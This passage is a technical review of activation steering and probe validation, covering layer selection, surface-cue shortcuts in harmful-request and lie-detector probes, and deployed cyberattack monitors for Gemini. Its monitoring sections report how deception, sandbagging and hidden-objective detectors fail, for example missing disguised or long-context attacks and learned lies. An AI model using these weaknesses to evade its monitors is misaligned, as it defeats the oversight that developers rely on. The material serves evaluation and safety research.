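Averaging a layer metric over neighbouring layers reduces noise, but it can hide a narrow range of layers where steering works well. Suppose steering raises a score by 0.6 at layer 12, has no effect at layers 10, 11, 13 and 14, and raises the score by 0.2 at each of layers 18 to 22. The average is 0.12 for layers 10 to 14 and 0.2 for layers 18 to 22. A developer who compares these averages will choose the later layers, even though steering at layer 12 has three times the effect of steering at any one of them.

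The effective region can be this narrow. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes a sweep over layers 1 to 31 with a vector that makes a model write more like a human user. Steering at layers 11 to 13 strongly raised scores for traits such as informality. From layer 19 on, stronger steering improved the scores little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. Averaging the scores over all layers, or even over the middle third, would greatly understate the best result.

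Choosing the single highest-scoring layer is also risky, because it may score highest partly by luck. With 50 validation questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points, and a sweep compares 22 layers. Averaging scores across neighbouring layers helps if those layers respond alike. A developer can get most of this benefit by using the average only to find a promising region, then testing each layer inside it, as Raj did.

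Some developers steer at several consecutive layers at once. Bajwa and Poesio, who chose their detection and steering layers separately, steered at the five consecutive layers with the largest summed effect, because the effect was spread across several layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering at one layer, chosen by probe accuracy, did not change the model's behaviour, and the change it made to the activations faded within a few layers. When the researchers steered at a range of layers, the change lasted to the output.

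Steering at several layers also adds a larger total push, which makes the comparison with one layer unfair. Wang and colleagues raised the joy score by 0.55 when they steered at four layers, each at full strength, and by 0.15 when they steered at layer 18 alone. They report that steering at four layers was 26 times as effective as steering at layer 27, the best probe layer. Steering at layer 18 alone was about 7 times as effective as steering at layer 27.

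Adding layers can also make steering worse. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) chose layers with an existing rule that combines separation with directional agreement. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average probability of the target answer was 73.8% with one layer, 81.4% with two and 75.1% with three.

### Shortening a sweep

The best evidence that a metric can save work comes from Hundia and colleagues, who steered only at the layers with the highest d′ and calculated how much of the full sweep's improvement they recovered. These are the medians over five behaviours and three models:

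| Outcome and activations used | Top layer only (5 runs) | Best of top three (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The full sweep took 110 runs, with five strengths at each of 22 layers. Testing three layers instead of one helped most where the metric was least reliable, because steering with each candidate could reveal a bad one. Some misses were large, which the medians don't show. For hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, using the last token before the response, the best of the top three layers scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.97 for the best layer overall.

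Hundia and colleagues did not compare these choices with three random layers or three near the middle, which might also recover most of the improvement if many layers steer well. Nguyen and colleagues included a random layer in their tests of six persona behaviours. Their separation measure equals d′²/(d′² + 4) when the classes have equal sizes, so it ranks layers in the same order as d′ would on the same activations. The layer with the highest separation beat a random layer in only two of five models. In Qwen 2.5 3B, steering at that layer lowered the average probability of the target answer from 64.3% to 61.1%.

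Nguyen and colleagues used a fixed steering strength of 1, whereas Hundia and colleagues chose the best of five strengths at each layer. A good layer can look poor at a fixed strength if its vector is too short or too long. The contrast suggests that a metric is better for shortlisting layers to tune than for choosing a layer without testing any steering.

Nguyen and colleagues' method scores a layer by the length of the shortest network of lines that connects all its pair differences. It therefore favours layers where the differences are spread out, which is almost the opposite of favouring separation. At least one of its two versions beat the rule based on separation and agreement in 10 of 15 comparisons. If two nearly opposite rules can both find useful layers, neither measures what makes a layer effective.

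For larger models, a longer shortlist is safer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranked layers by directional agreement at the last token of the prompt, then searched only the top 15 for the best layer and strength. Across 20 concepts and three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, this search needed 8.2 trials on average to reach 95% of the best score found, compared with 13.7 when searching all layers. The final score hardly changed on average, but the restriction clearly lowered it in 8 of 60 combinations of concept and model, by up to 10.8 points. In most of these cases, the ranking at the end of the prompt did not match the ranking over the response. A developer can check for such a mismatch before steering and widen the search if they find one.

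A layer metric can therefore shorten a sweep if the developer uses it to shortlist several layers, tunes the strength at each and picks the one that steers best. Logit-lens accuracy suits promoting one known token, although using the second-to-last layer worked nearly as well in Gemma 2 2B. For other behaviours, separation or directional agreement is more practical, though Bhattarai and Alhanai found that separation ranks layers within a dataset less well than it ranks datasets. Adding a middle layer to the shortlist takes only a few more runs and lets the developer check whether the metric improves on that default.

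No metric has replaced the layer sweep for a new kind of behaviour, model or output. There is also little reason to avoid a sweep in multiple-choice tests. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with one that selects layers by steering on labelled validation questions. The validation method took 15.9 minutes for all six behaviours, compared with 8.4 for theirs, and raised the average probability of the target answer from 78.9% to 81.3%. A shortlist of layers saves much more time when every run requires long responses and a judge to score them.

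## Whether held-out probe accuracy predicts detection on new data

Developers also use probes to monitor deployed models, for example to flag harmful requests or deceptive answers. They usually check a probe on examples held out from training. A high score shows that the probe did more than memorise its training examples. The probe could still score well by detecting other cues instead of the intended property, because the held-out examples come from the same source and contain the same cues.

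### Why a random split keeps the cues

Suppose a developer takes harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, and 98% of the harmful requests but only 2% of the harmless ones are questions. A random split keeps these shares about the same in the training and held-out sets, so a probe that detected only questions would classify about 98% of the held-out examples correctly. If harmful and harmless requests were equally likely to be questions after deployment, the same probe would do no better than chance. A larger held-out set from the same datasets would make the accuracy estimate more precise but would not reveal the problem.

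Testing the probe on data from another source can show whether it relies on any cue that the new source lacks, including cues that a surface-cue audit does not count. For example, Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes did much worse on role-play answers than on held-out data.

### Harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for harmful requests on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families (4 to 72 billion parameters). They recorded the last layer's activation at the last token of each request and trained a support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave the widest gap between two classes. The harmless training requests came from Alpaca, a set of instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the range of accuracy across the seven models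 on held-out data and on three new datasets.

| Harmful training data | Held-out | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, but in their detailed results it fell by 4 to 21 points on the harmless requests and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful ones.

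Each new dataset contains only one class, so accuracy on HarmBench is the share of requests that the probe flagged. The probe may still have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones but used a threshold that was wrong for the new data. An AUROC for HarmBench and Dolly together would help show whether it did, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. Either way, the failure is serious for a monitor with a fixed threshold. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the Gemma 3 27B probe flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly requests and none of the harmful HarmBench ones.

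A difference in format could explain this result. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that separated questions from instructions would do very well on the held-out data but miss nearly all the new harmful requests.

Several controls suggest that the probes relied on superficial patterns. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on held-out data, so a classifier can pass the standard test without a model's activations. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make each harmful request harmless while keeping its structure and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as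 how to "kill" a Python process.

The probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of the cleaned requests as harmless after GPT-4o reworded them, which suggests that the original phrasing had caused the false alarms. But the researchers did not test reworded harmful requests, so this control does not rule out that the probes would label almost any reworded text as harmless.

When asked directly whether a request was harmful, three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. But they may compute the answer only when asked, so this does not prove that a better probe could have read it from the same activations.

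### Training data that separates the cue from the label

The training data in these experiments contained no harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, so relying on style did not lower the probes' accuracy on that data. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the effect of adding similar examples. The probes classified prompts to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as coming from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Evaluation prompts usually have a fixed format, such as multiple choice, while ordinary prompts are free-form. Devbunova matched the two groups for length and had another model rewrite ordinary prompts in a benchmark format.

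A probe trained on the usual contrast between benchmark and ordinary prompts labelled 98.8% of the benchmark prompts as evaluation, but it also mislabelled 94.5% of the ordinary prompts that had been rewritten in a benchmark format. Giving ordinary prompts an academic tone without that format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the format. Devbunova then added rewritten ordinary prompts and conversational evaluation prompts to the training data, which reduced the error on rewritten prompts to 7.2%.

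This success again comes from a random split, and all the conversational evaluation prompts came from one dialogue dataset. The new probe clearly relied less on format but may have learned to recognise individual datasets instead.

Lie detectors have a similar problem with instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight published probes on models that answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther. One of the probes, Did-You-Lie, was introduced in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) and reads the model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied.

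With each answer after the prompt that had produced it, most of the published probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But all the false answers then follow a character prompt and all the true ones follow the normal prompt, so the prompt alone reveals the label. To remove this cue, the researchers placed both answers after the character prompt. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer obeyed it. These are the AUROCs of four published probes and a new one:

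| Probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | True answer disobeys format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Cundy DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC near 0 means the probe scored almost all the false answers as more truthful than the true ones. So the published probes tracked obedience much more closely than truth in the formatting test.

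The new probe's training data includes questions where the system prompt calls for a wrong answer. The data contains both the right and the wrong answer, labelled true and false, so obedience and likelihood no longer predict the label. The probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, since the training data covered the same conflict. The result with the character prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

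Passing tests for known cues does not guarantee good detection on new data. On Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie was nearly perfect on all three cue tests that von Klinski and colleagues built, but its AUROC with the shared character prompt was only 0.171. Some other cue must have skewed its scores.

### Which directions carry over

A probe may fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes on three other datasets. In two of them, an agent hides insider trading, either in a written report or when questioned. The third is about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

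Yoo and Skapars varied which directions in the activations the probe could use. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the training activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. They kept the first 100 of these components. Starting with none selected, they repeatedly added the one that most improved detection on labelled examples from the new dataset. They used the new labels only to choose components, and the probe's weights still came from the role-play data.

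| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play training, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play training, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play training, components chosen with new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Training on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

With about 15 well-chosen components, the role-play data was almost as useful for training as the new data, so the original probe had relied on the wrong directions. The third dataset, about questioning, is less informative because the original probe already reached 0.874 on it.

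Simple statistics did not identify the components that transfer. Choosing the components with the most variance worked only on the questioning dataset. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave about the same results as using all components, so the components the probe weighted most heavily were not the ones that generalised. Even the weights of a probe trained on the new dataset were unreliable. The components with the largest weights in that probe worked well for the insider trading report, but gave an AUROC below 0.5 for sandbagging when the researchers retrained the probe on role-play data.

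A language model did better. For each component, it was given the eight role-play texts with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated how well that difference would generalise. For the insider trading report, a probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the best choice, but for sandbagging it closed only 25%. This method needs no data from the new setting, so a developer could use it before deployment. However, the evidence comes from one model and one training dataset, and the sandbagging probe remained poor.

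### Text that the monitored model did not write

Developers often train probes on off-policy text (text the monitored model did not write) because using existing datasets or synthetic examples is easier than waiting for the model to misbehave. But the model may process its own text differently.

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested probes on seven reasoning models. The probes read a model's activations as it reasoned and predicted whether its final answer would be harmful. The study compared three forms of training data, all drawn from existing safety datasets: the monitored model's own reasoning in response to the prompts, the datasets' original messages, and those messages inside a template with a question about whether they are harmful.

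On test prompts from WildGuardMix, one of these datasets, the average AUROC was 0.960 after training on the model's own reasoning, 0.940 with the original messages and 0.921 with the template. Off-policy text therefore lowered AUROC by 2 to 4 points on average. For the two Gemma 4 models, the template lowered it by 10 to 12 points, although those estimates are less precise.

Changing the dataset mattered far more. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on Aegis, the average AUROC was 0.66, and on Gemma 4 12B it was 0.31, well below chance. Both datasets concern harmful content, so a shared topic was not enough for the probes to transfer reliably.

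Off-policy training can also affect when a probe works. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes probes trained on synthetic reasoning about dilemmas and tested on a model's own reasoning. The probes carried no information about the model's choice before the reasoning began, and detected it only as it unfolded in the text. The test was fairly easy, because the writer of the synthetic text had seen excerpts of the model's real reasoning.

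For lie detection, the reason the model lies may matter more than who wrote the training text. Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute compared lies induced by a prompt with lies learned through fine-tuning. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and used the models' written reasoning to check that the models still held the belief they denied.

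The researchers tested two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities. The detectors' median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.81 to 0.85 for prompted lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 for learned ones, with Did-You-Lie scoring highest. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. A probe that scores well on prompted lies may therefore do little better than chance at detecting the hidden objectives that safety researchers most want to find.

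### What Google tested before deployment

The fullest account of testing for a deployed probe is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained them on short requests and multi-turn conversations. Every test set differed from the training data in some way, and some had no counterpart in training, such as requests buried in more than 900,000 tokens of code. The table shows the error rates of three probes trained without long inputs.

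| Test | Linear probe, average over tokens | Attention probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Long-context attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
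| Harmless security requests flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary long requests flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages scores across tokens. Suppose an attack of 200 tokens scores 5 points higher per token than ordinary text. It would raise the average by 1 point in a request of 1,000 tokens, but by only about 0.001 points in a request of 900,000 tokens, which is too small for any practical threshold to detect.

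The selected probe instead averages scores over 10-token windows and uses the highest average, so the surrounding text cannot dilute an attack. But a long request contains more windows that could trigger a false alarm. A related design that uses the highest single-token score missed no long-context attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long requests.

The attention probe and a probe found by AlphaEvolve, an automated program search, missed almost the same share of short attacks (10.0% and 9.7%), but on long inputs they missed 87.9% and 4.8%. Results on short attacks alone would not have revealed this difference. Training the attention probe on long inputs cut its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

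Kramár and colleagues also evaluated each probe at a fixed threshold instead of by AUROC. They chose the threshold on validation data, giving a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times the weight of a missed attack. When they sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of requests that the probe was least certain about, the error was lower than with either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide. Google used these findings in the probes it deployed for Gemini users. In these tests, however, the selected probe still missed over 40% of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

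### AUROC at a strict alarm rate

A monitor that checks many harmless cases needs a very low false-positive rate. AUROC barely reflects performance there because it averages the share of positives caught over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 2% contributes at most 0.02. A probe that caught nothing below a 2% false-positive rate and everything above it would still have an AUROC of 0.98.

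*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents under pressure during everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and compares what they report to the user with what they did. The researchers replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations to detect explicit false claims.

The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught all 37 deceptive transcripts at a 5% false-positive rate, but only 56.8% at 2% and 18.9% at 1%. With so few positives, the 95% intervals for the last two detection rates are wide, roughly 41–71% and 9–34%.

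Suppose 1 in 1,000 tasks involves deception and the monitor checks 100,000 tasks. There are then 100 deceptive tasks and 99,900 honest ones. If the false-positive rates applied to whole tasks, the expected numbers would be:

| False-positive rate | Deceptive tasks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

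At best, about 1 alarm in 36 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct while the probe still caught 57 deceptive tasks, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.06%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was that low would require testing about 5,300 honest tasks, even if none of them caused a false alarm, and the test set had 295.

The actual numbers would probably be worse, because Zhang and colleagues set the false-positive rate per turn, and their agents took an average of 16 turns per task. If false alarms were independent between turns, a 2% rate per turn would trigger at least one in about 28% of honest tasks (1 − 0.98¹⁶), or about 27,600 false alarms for 57 correct ones. False alarms probably cluster in the same tasks, which would lower the total.

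AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a mistake in setting the threshold can also go unnoticed. An earlier deception probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code that set its threshold. After they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2%.

### Probes that transferred

Some probes have done well on data very different from their training data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic messages to detect situations where a model's response could have serious consequences. They then tested the probes on existing datasets that included medical notes, dialogues and tool use. The best probe design on Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development splits of these datasets.

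The training data probably helped. GPT-4o's first attempts relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it invent varied situations first and then write messages in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They removed examples with ambiguous labels and examples that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". The training messages therefore looked different from the test data, but fewer of them contained surface cues that a probe could easily learn instead of the concept.

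Even this probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Adding only 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved its AUROC. The synthetic data still helped with 256 such examples.

High-stakes situations may also be an unusually easy concept to transfer. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (October 2026) compared three concepts using Gemma 3 27B. Each concept covers several kinds of conversation. For instruction following, these include unjustified refusals, biased answers and contradictions of a supplied document. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others, using both generated and real conversations.

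| Concept | Held-out AUROC, same data | Transfer between kinds, generated | Transfer between kinds, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.981 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | at least 0.984 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction followed | 0.980 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Held-out AUROC was almost the same for all three concepts, but transfer on real conversations ranged from 0.59 to 0.87. A developer who saw only the held-out scores would have had no reason to expect a difference. The high-stakes probes had more real examples to train on, which may explain part of their advantage, but the concepts ranked in the same order on generated conversations.

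The difference comes from how much the kinds of conversation have in common. When Checkervarty left one kind out of the generated training data and tested on it, training on the remaining kinds still gave 95% of the full improvement in AUROC for high-stakes situations, 90% for harmful replies and about two-thirds for instruction following. A developer can run this test before deployment because it needs only training data sorted by kind. But it may overstate transfer on generated text, where Checkervarty measured higher transfer for every concept.

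Deception probes have transferred well too. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on Qwen models detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and that probes also transferred between prompt formats and languages. Because activations differ in size between models, the method describes each one by its similarity to 48 shared reference points. In the language test, the signal remained after neutral padding made the honest prompts as long as the lying ones, so length does not explain it. But the prompts still differed in other ways, and the probe may partly detect an instruction to lie. All these lies were prompted, and Cooney and colleagues' detectors also caught prompted lies but then failed on learned ones.

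## What a sound validation requires

Correlations such as 0.76 describe how well a check ranks many datasets, but a developer usually has to decide about one or two.

### What a correlation buys

Suppose that a metric and steerability are jointly normal with correlation r. A dataset in the top half on the metric is then in the top half for steerability with probability

p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This follows from writing standardised steerability as r times the metric plus √(1 − r²) times independent noise. A plot of the metric against the noise looks the same in every direction, so the share of datasets in a wedge from the centre depends only on the wedge's angle. Datasets that are above average on both the metric and steerability fill a wedge of angle π/2 + arcsin(r) out of 2π. Doubling that share gives p.

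The probability p is about 77% at r = 0.76, Bhattarai and Alhanai's pooled correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio, and about 69% at r = 0.56, their correlation for layers within a dataset. Guessing gives 50%, and 90% requires a correlation of 0.95. The formula also gives the chance that the metric picks the better of two random datasets, because the difference in their metric values and the difference in their outcomes have the same correlation r.

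Choosing between two promising datasets is harder. If a developer discards the half of the datasets that score lowest on the metric, the correlation among the rest falls from 0.76 to about 0.58, because they differ less on the metric while the noise stays the same. The correlations come from multiple-choice questions, and for generated text, Bas and Novak's correlation near zero would make the metric no better than chance at picking the better dataset.

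### Which mistake costs more

Suppose the 50 datasets with the highest steerability, out of 100 candidates, count as good. If the metric correlates with steerability at r = 0.76, selecting the top 50 by the metric keeps about 39 good datasets and 11 weak ones, and discards 11 good ones. If a developer deployed a vector from each of the selected datasets, more than a fifth of those vectors would come from weak datasets.

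If a steering test follows screening, it can catch the weak datasets that remain, and screening reduces the number of tests needed to find each good one. Testing all 100 candidates takes 2 tests per good dataset found. Testing only the top half takes 1.3 but loses 23% of the good datasets. Discarding only the bottom quarter takes 1.6 and loses about 5%.

A deployed vector that fails can weaken refusals or damage answers for many users, so a good metric score alone should never justify deployment. Rejecting a good dataset does little harm when there are dozens of alternatives, but when it is the only dataset for a behaviour, rejecting it may mean giving up on steering that behaviour. In that case, a low score is better treated as a reason to inspect the pairs.

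### Testing the predictor itself

A metric needs validation too, on datasets that weren't used to choose it or its threshold. If 20 useless metrics, unrelated to each other, were tested on 38 datasets, the strongest correlation with steering would typically be about 0.35 in absolute value by chance. Thresholds have the same problem, and Billa set the go/no-go thresholds for logit-lens accuracy partly on a model that was also used to test them. A metric should also be tested on new models, because its correlation with steering can vary between them. In the Pythia series, Billa's correlation between logit-lens accuracy and steering rose from 0.42 in the model with 160 million parameters to 0.86 in the one with 6.9 billion.

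A validation should hold the layer fixed if the quality check will be used to choose between datasets, and hold the dataset fixed if it will be used to choose between layers. Researchers should also report the correlation between the check and steering performance among only those datasets whose vectors steer at least somewhat.

The result of a validation also depends on which outcome it uses. Billa divided the steering effect by the change it caused on 50 unrelated prompts. In three models, logit-lens accuracy had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with this ratio, compared with 0.86 or more for the raw effect. A metric that predicts the size of the steering effect may therefore be worse at predicting its size relative to side effects.

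Finally, a metric has to take less work than a small steering test. It saves almost no work on two-option questions, where computing a vector from 250 pairs takes 500 runs of the model and testing it on 50 questions at seven strengths takes 350. Testing on generated text takes more work. *AxBench* uses 10 instructions at 14 strengths for each concept, or 140 responses, and a judge model gives each response three ratings. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, say this kind of search takes a lot of compute because it needs hundreds of responses for every vector.

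Screening that takes little compute is therefore most useful when responses are long, models are large and there are many candidates. Checks on the pairs can also reveal what to repair, such as duplicates or swapped labels, whereas a failed steering test shows only that something is wrong. But no metric computed from the training data can show how the vector will behave on different questions, what else it will change, or whether a prompt would work better.

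### Four criteria for steering tests

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, objected that evaluations relied mainly on subjective demonstrations. They proposed four criteria for a steering test:

- It uses open-ended text, as the intended application does.
- It considers the probabilities behind the text, because a single sample may be unrepresentative.
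- It allows comparisons between behaviours.
- It includes an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

Their examples show why the first two matter. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to accept correction, then asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model agreed when the prompt gave two answer options, but when it didn't, the model replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. In another example, a vector for myopia seemed to have failed, since the model chose to wait for a better car. But at the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" both had a probability of 0.39, so another sample could easily have produced the opposite choice.

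For their own test, they had GPT-4 write continuations that did and did not show the behaviour for 50 open-ended prompts, and measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. The myopia vector made the patient continuations less likely, as intended, but also slightly lowered the likelihood of the impatient ones. A measure based only on the gap between the two would have hidden that second drop. The steered model writes nothing in this test, so the test cannot detect incoherent output.

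Later benchmarks have widely adopted open-ended text, common scales and baselines, but most score only the sampled text, not probabilities. *FaithSteer-BENCH*, discussed below, instead measures answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions, without generating text.

### Prompting as the baseline

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the judge's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives 0. They chose the steering strength on five instructions and scored it on the other five. These are average results, with detection measured by AUROC:

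| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning of activations (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high as the probe on steering. The prompt's steering score was almost four times that of the mean difference. Detection scores would not have predicted either gap.

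In the training data, instructions for the positive examples came from one genre (text, code or mathematics), while those for the negative examples came from all three. The mean difference may therefore partly encode genre, a surface cue. Genre cannot explain the whole gap, because prompting still did much better when Yang and colleagues used pairs that shared an instruction.

Prompting is a reasonable baseline because a developer who wants a behaviour has no reason to ignore the easiest way of getting it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, note that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. On AxBench, their method, which uses labelled data to choose sparse autoencoder features, performed nearly as well as fine-tuning but worse than prompting.

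Training the vector on the desired responses has narrowed the gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, with an objective that favours steered over unsteered responses. Bao and colleagues trained the vector's strength together with its direction and added the vector at only four prompt tokens. The table compares this prompt-only vector with prompting and with a similar vector added at every token.

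| Measure and method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench score, written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| AxBench score, prompt-only vector | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Arithmetic, unsteered | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Arithmetic, written prompt | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Arithmetic, prompt-only vector | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic, vector at every token | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |

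The prompt-only vector beat prompting on two of the three models by AxBench's measure, but it reduced arithmetic accuracy more than prompting did on all three. Applying the vector at every token nearly destroyed the models' arithmetic ability, although its AxBench scores were respectable (0.769 to 0.982). A test of fluency and relevance on ordinary instructions would not have detected this loss.

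In a broader comparison, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) tested 23 methods and averaged eleven measures of side effects, covering language quality, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. On both Gemma 2 models, any activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also caused more side effects. The average weights all eleven measures equally, which may not suit a particular application. A developer who steers for safety should look at each safety measure separately, because *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that interventions on one safety behaviour routinely affect others.

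One clear advantage of vectors is that they remained more effective than prompting, the weakest method, when Bao and colleagues added instructions to suppress the target concept. If users may try to override the behaviour, the comparison with prompting should include such attempts.

### Random vectors and individual inputs

Steering a model strongly in almost any direction can change what it writes. A disrupted model might say "I don't know" more often, for example, even if the vector has nothing to do with uncertainty. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared each direction in their abstention experiment with a random direction that had the same side effect on unrelated text.

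Yang and colleagues' control was the mean difference between two random halves of the training examples. This control is probably stricter than a random direction, because it points in a direction along which the model's activations vary. A developer can build several such vectors and scale each until its side effect matches the real vector's. Nineteen controls are enough for a test at the 5% level, because a real vector that was no better than the controls would beat all 19 only 1 time in 20.

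A validation should report the share of anti-steerable inputs alongside the average effect. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 5%, a developer needs to test 59 representative inputs and find that none are anti-steerable. AxBench uses five test instructions per concept, which is enough to average over 500 concepts but far too few to judge one vector.

Counting anti-steerable cases is harder in generated text, because two responses to the same prompt can differ even without steering. A developer can generate several responses per prompt with and without steering, then compare the average scores. Comparing two sets of unsteered responses in the same way shows how many apparent failures sampling alone produces.

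### New formats and criteria fixed in advance

The final test should include prompts that differ from the training data in format, language or wording. When Yang and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with mean-difference vectors, the concept score rose almost as much for prompts in four other languages (0.309) as for English prompts (0.314). But the loss of fluency increased from 0.26 to 0.58 and the loss of relevance from 0.27 to 0.61, which the concept score alone would not have shown.

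In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) run such tests under fixed rules. They choose the steering strength on calibration data and the pass marks on separate development data, then keep both unchanged. A method has to pass three gates: a strong and stable effect, little loss on unrelated benchmarks, and an effect that survives changes to the prompt. For refusal, they tested two methods on four models, and none of the eight combinations passed the first gate, though some had looked useful. For example, a mean-difference vector raised accuracy on the refusal questions from 66% to 78% in Llama 2 7B Chat.

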